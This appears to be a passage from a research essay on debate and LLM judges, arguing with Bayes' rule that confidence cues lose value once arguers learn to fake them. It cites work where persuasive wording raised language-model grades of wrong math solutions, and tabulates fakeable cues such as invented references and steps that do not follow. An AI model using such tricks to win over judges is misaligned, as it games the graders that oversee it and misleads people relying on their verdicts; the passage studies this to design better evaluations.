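Judges can reasonably respond to style, since confident people may know more and clear writing makes an argument easier to check. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* acknowledges that bold language can come from strong results. Dafoe and colleagues' account of how people read surveys also implies that sensible readers will use such cues, based on patterns they have seen in the real world. A rewriting experiment that assigns confidence at random may count these reasonable inferences as bias.

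This objection is right about individual readers, but the value of a cue depends on who produces it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

Odds after hearing confidence = odds before × P(confident if right) ÷ P(confident if wrong)

Suppose half of all speakers are right, and that 80% of those who are right sound confident, compared with 40% of those who are wrong. A confident speaker is then right two thirds of the time, so a judge should give confidence some weight. But if speakers learn that confidence wins and all of them start to sound confident, a confident speaker is right only half the time. A judge who keeps using the old rule will then trust too many wrong answers.

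Training a model to win debates encourages this kind of learning, and ordinary writers can do it too. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* found that the rhetoric in machine learning abstracts became much stronger after 2023, largely because authors used language models to help them write. *Can You Trick the Grader?* shows that faked cues can work. Adding persuasive language to incorrect mathematics solutions, without otherwise changing them, raised the scores language models gave them by up to 8% on average.

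The same feature of style can be useful in one form and easy to fake in another:

| Feature | What a judge may use | What an arguer can fake |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A record of being right when confident | Words such as "definitely" |
| Clarity | Steps that the judge can check | Numbered steps that don't follow from each other |
| Detail | Facts that the judge can look up | Invented references |
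| Technical language | Exact terms that make a claim testable | Terms that only sound expert |

Of the style features, clarity has the strongest case for being a legitimate influence on a judge, because the judge can use it to check an argument without treating it as a sign of quality. If a wrong solution sets out each step plainly, the judge is more likely to find the error, so being clear doesn't help the person arguing for it. Clarity loses this benefit if the judge rewards a tidy layout without checking the steps.

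Researchers can find out which is happening by restyling right and wrong arguments in the same way and checking whether judges get better at telling them apart. Confidence needs a different test because its value depends on the speaker's record. Researchers could show judges how often each speaker had been right when confident and check whether the judges then trusted reliable speakers more and ignored the confidence of the others.
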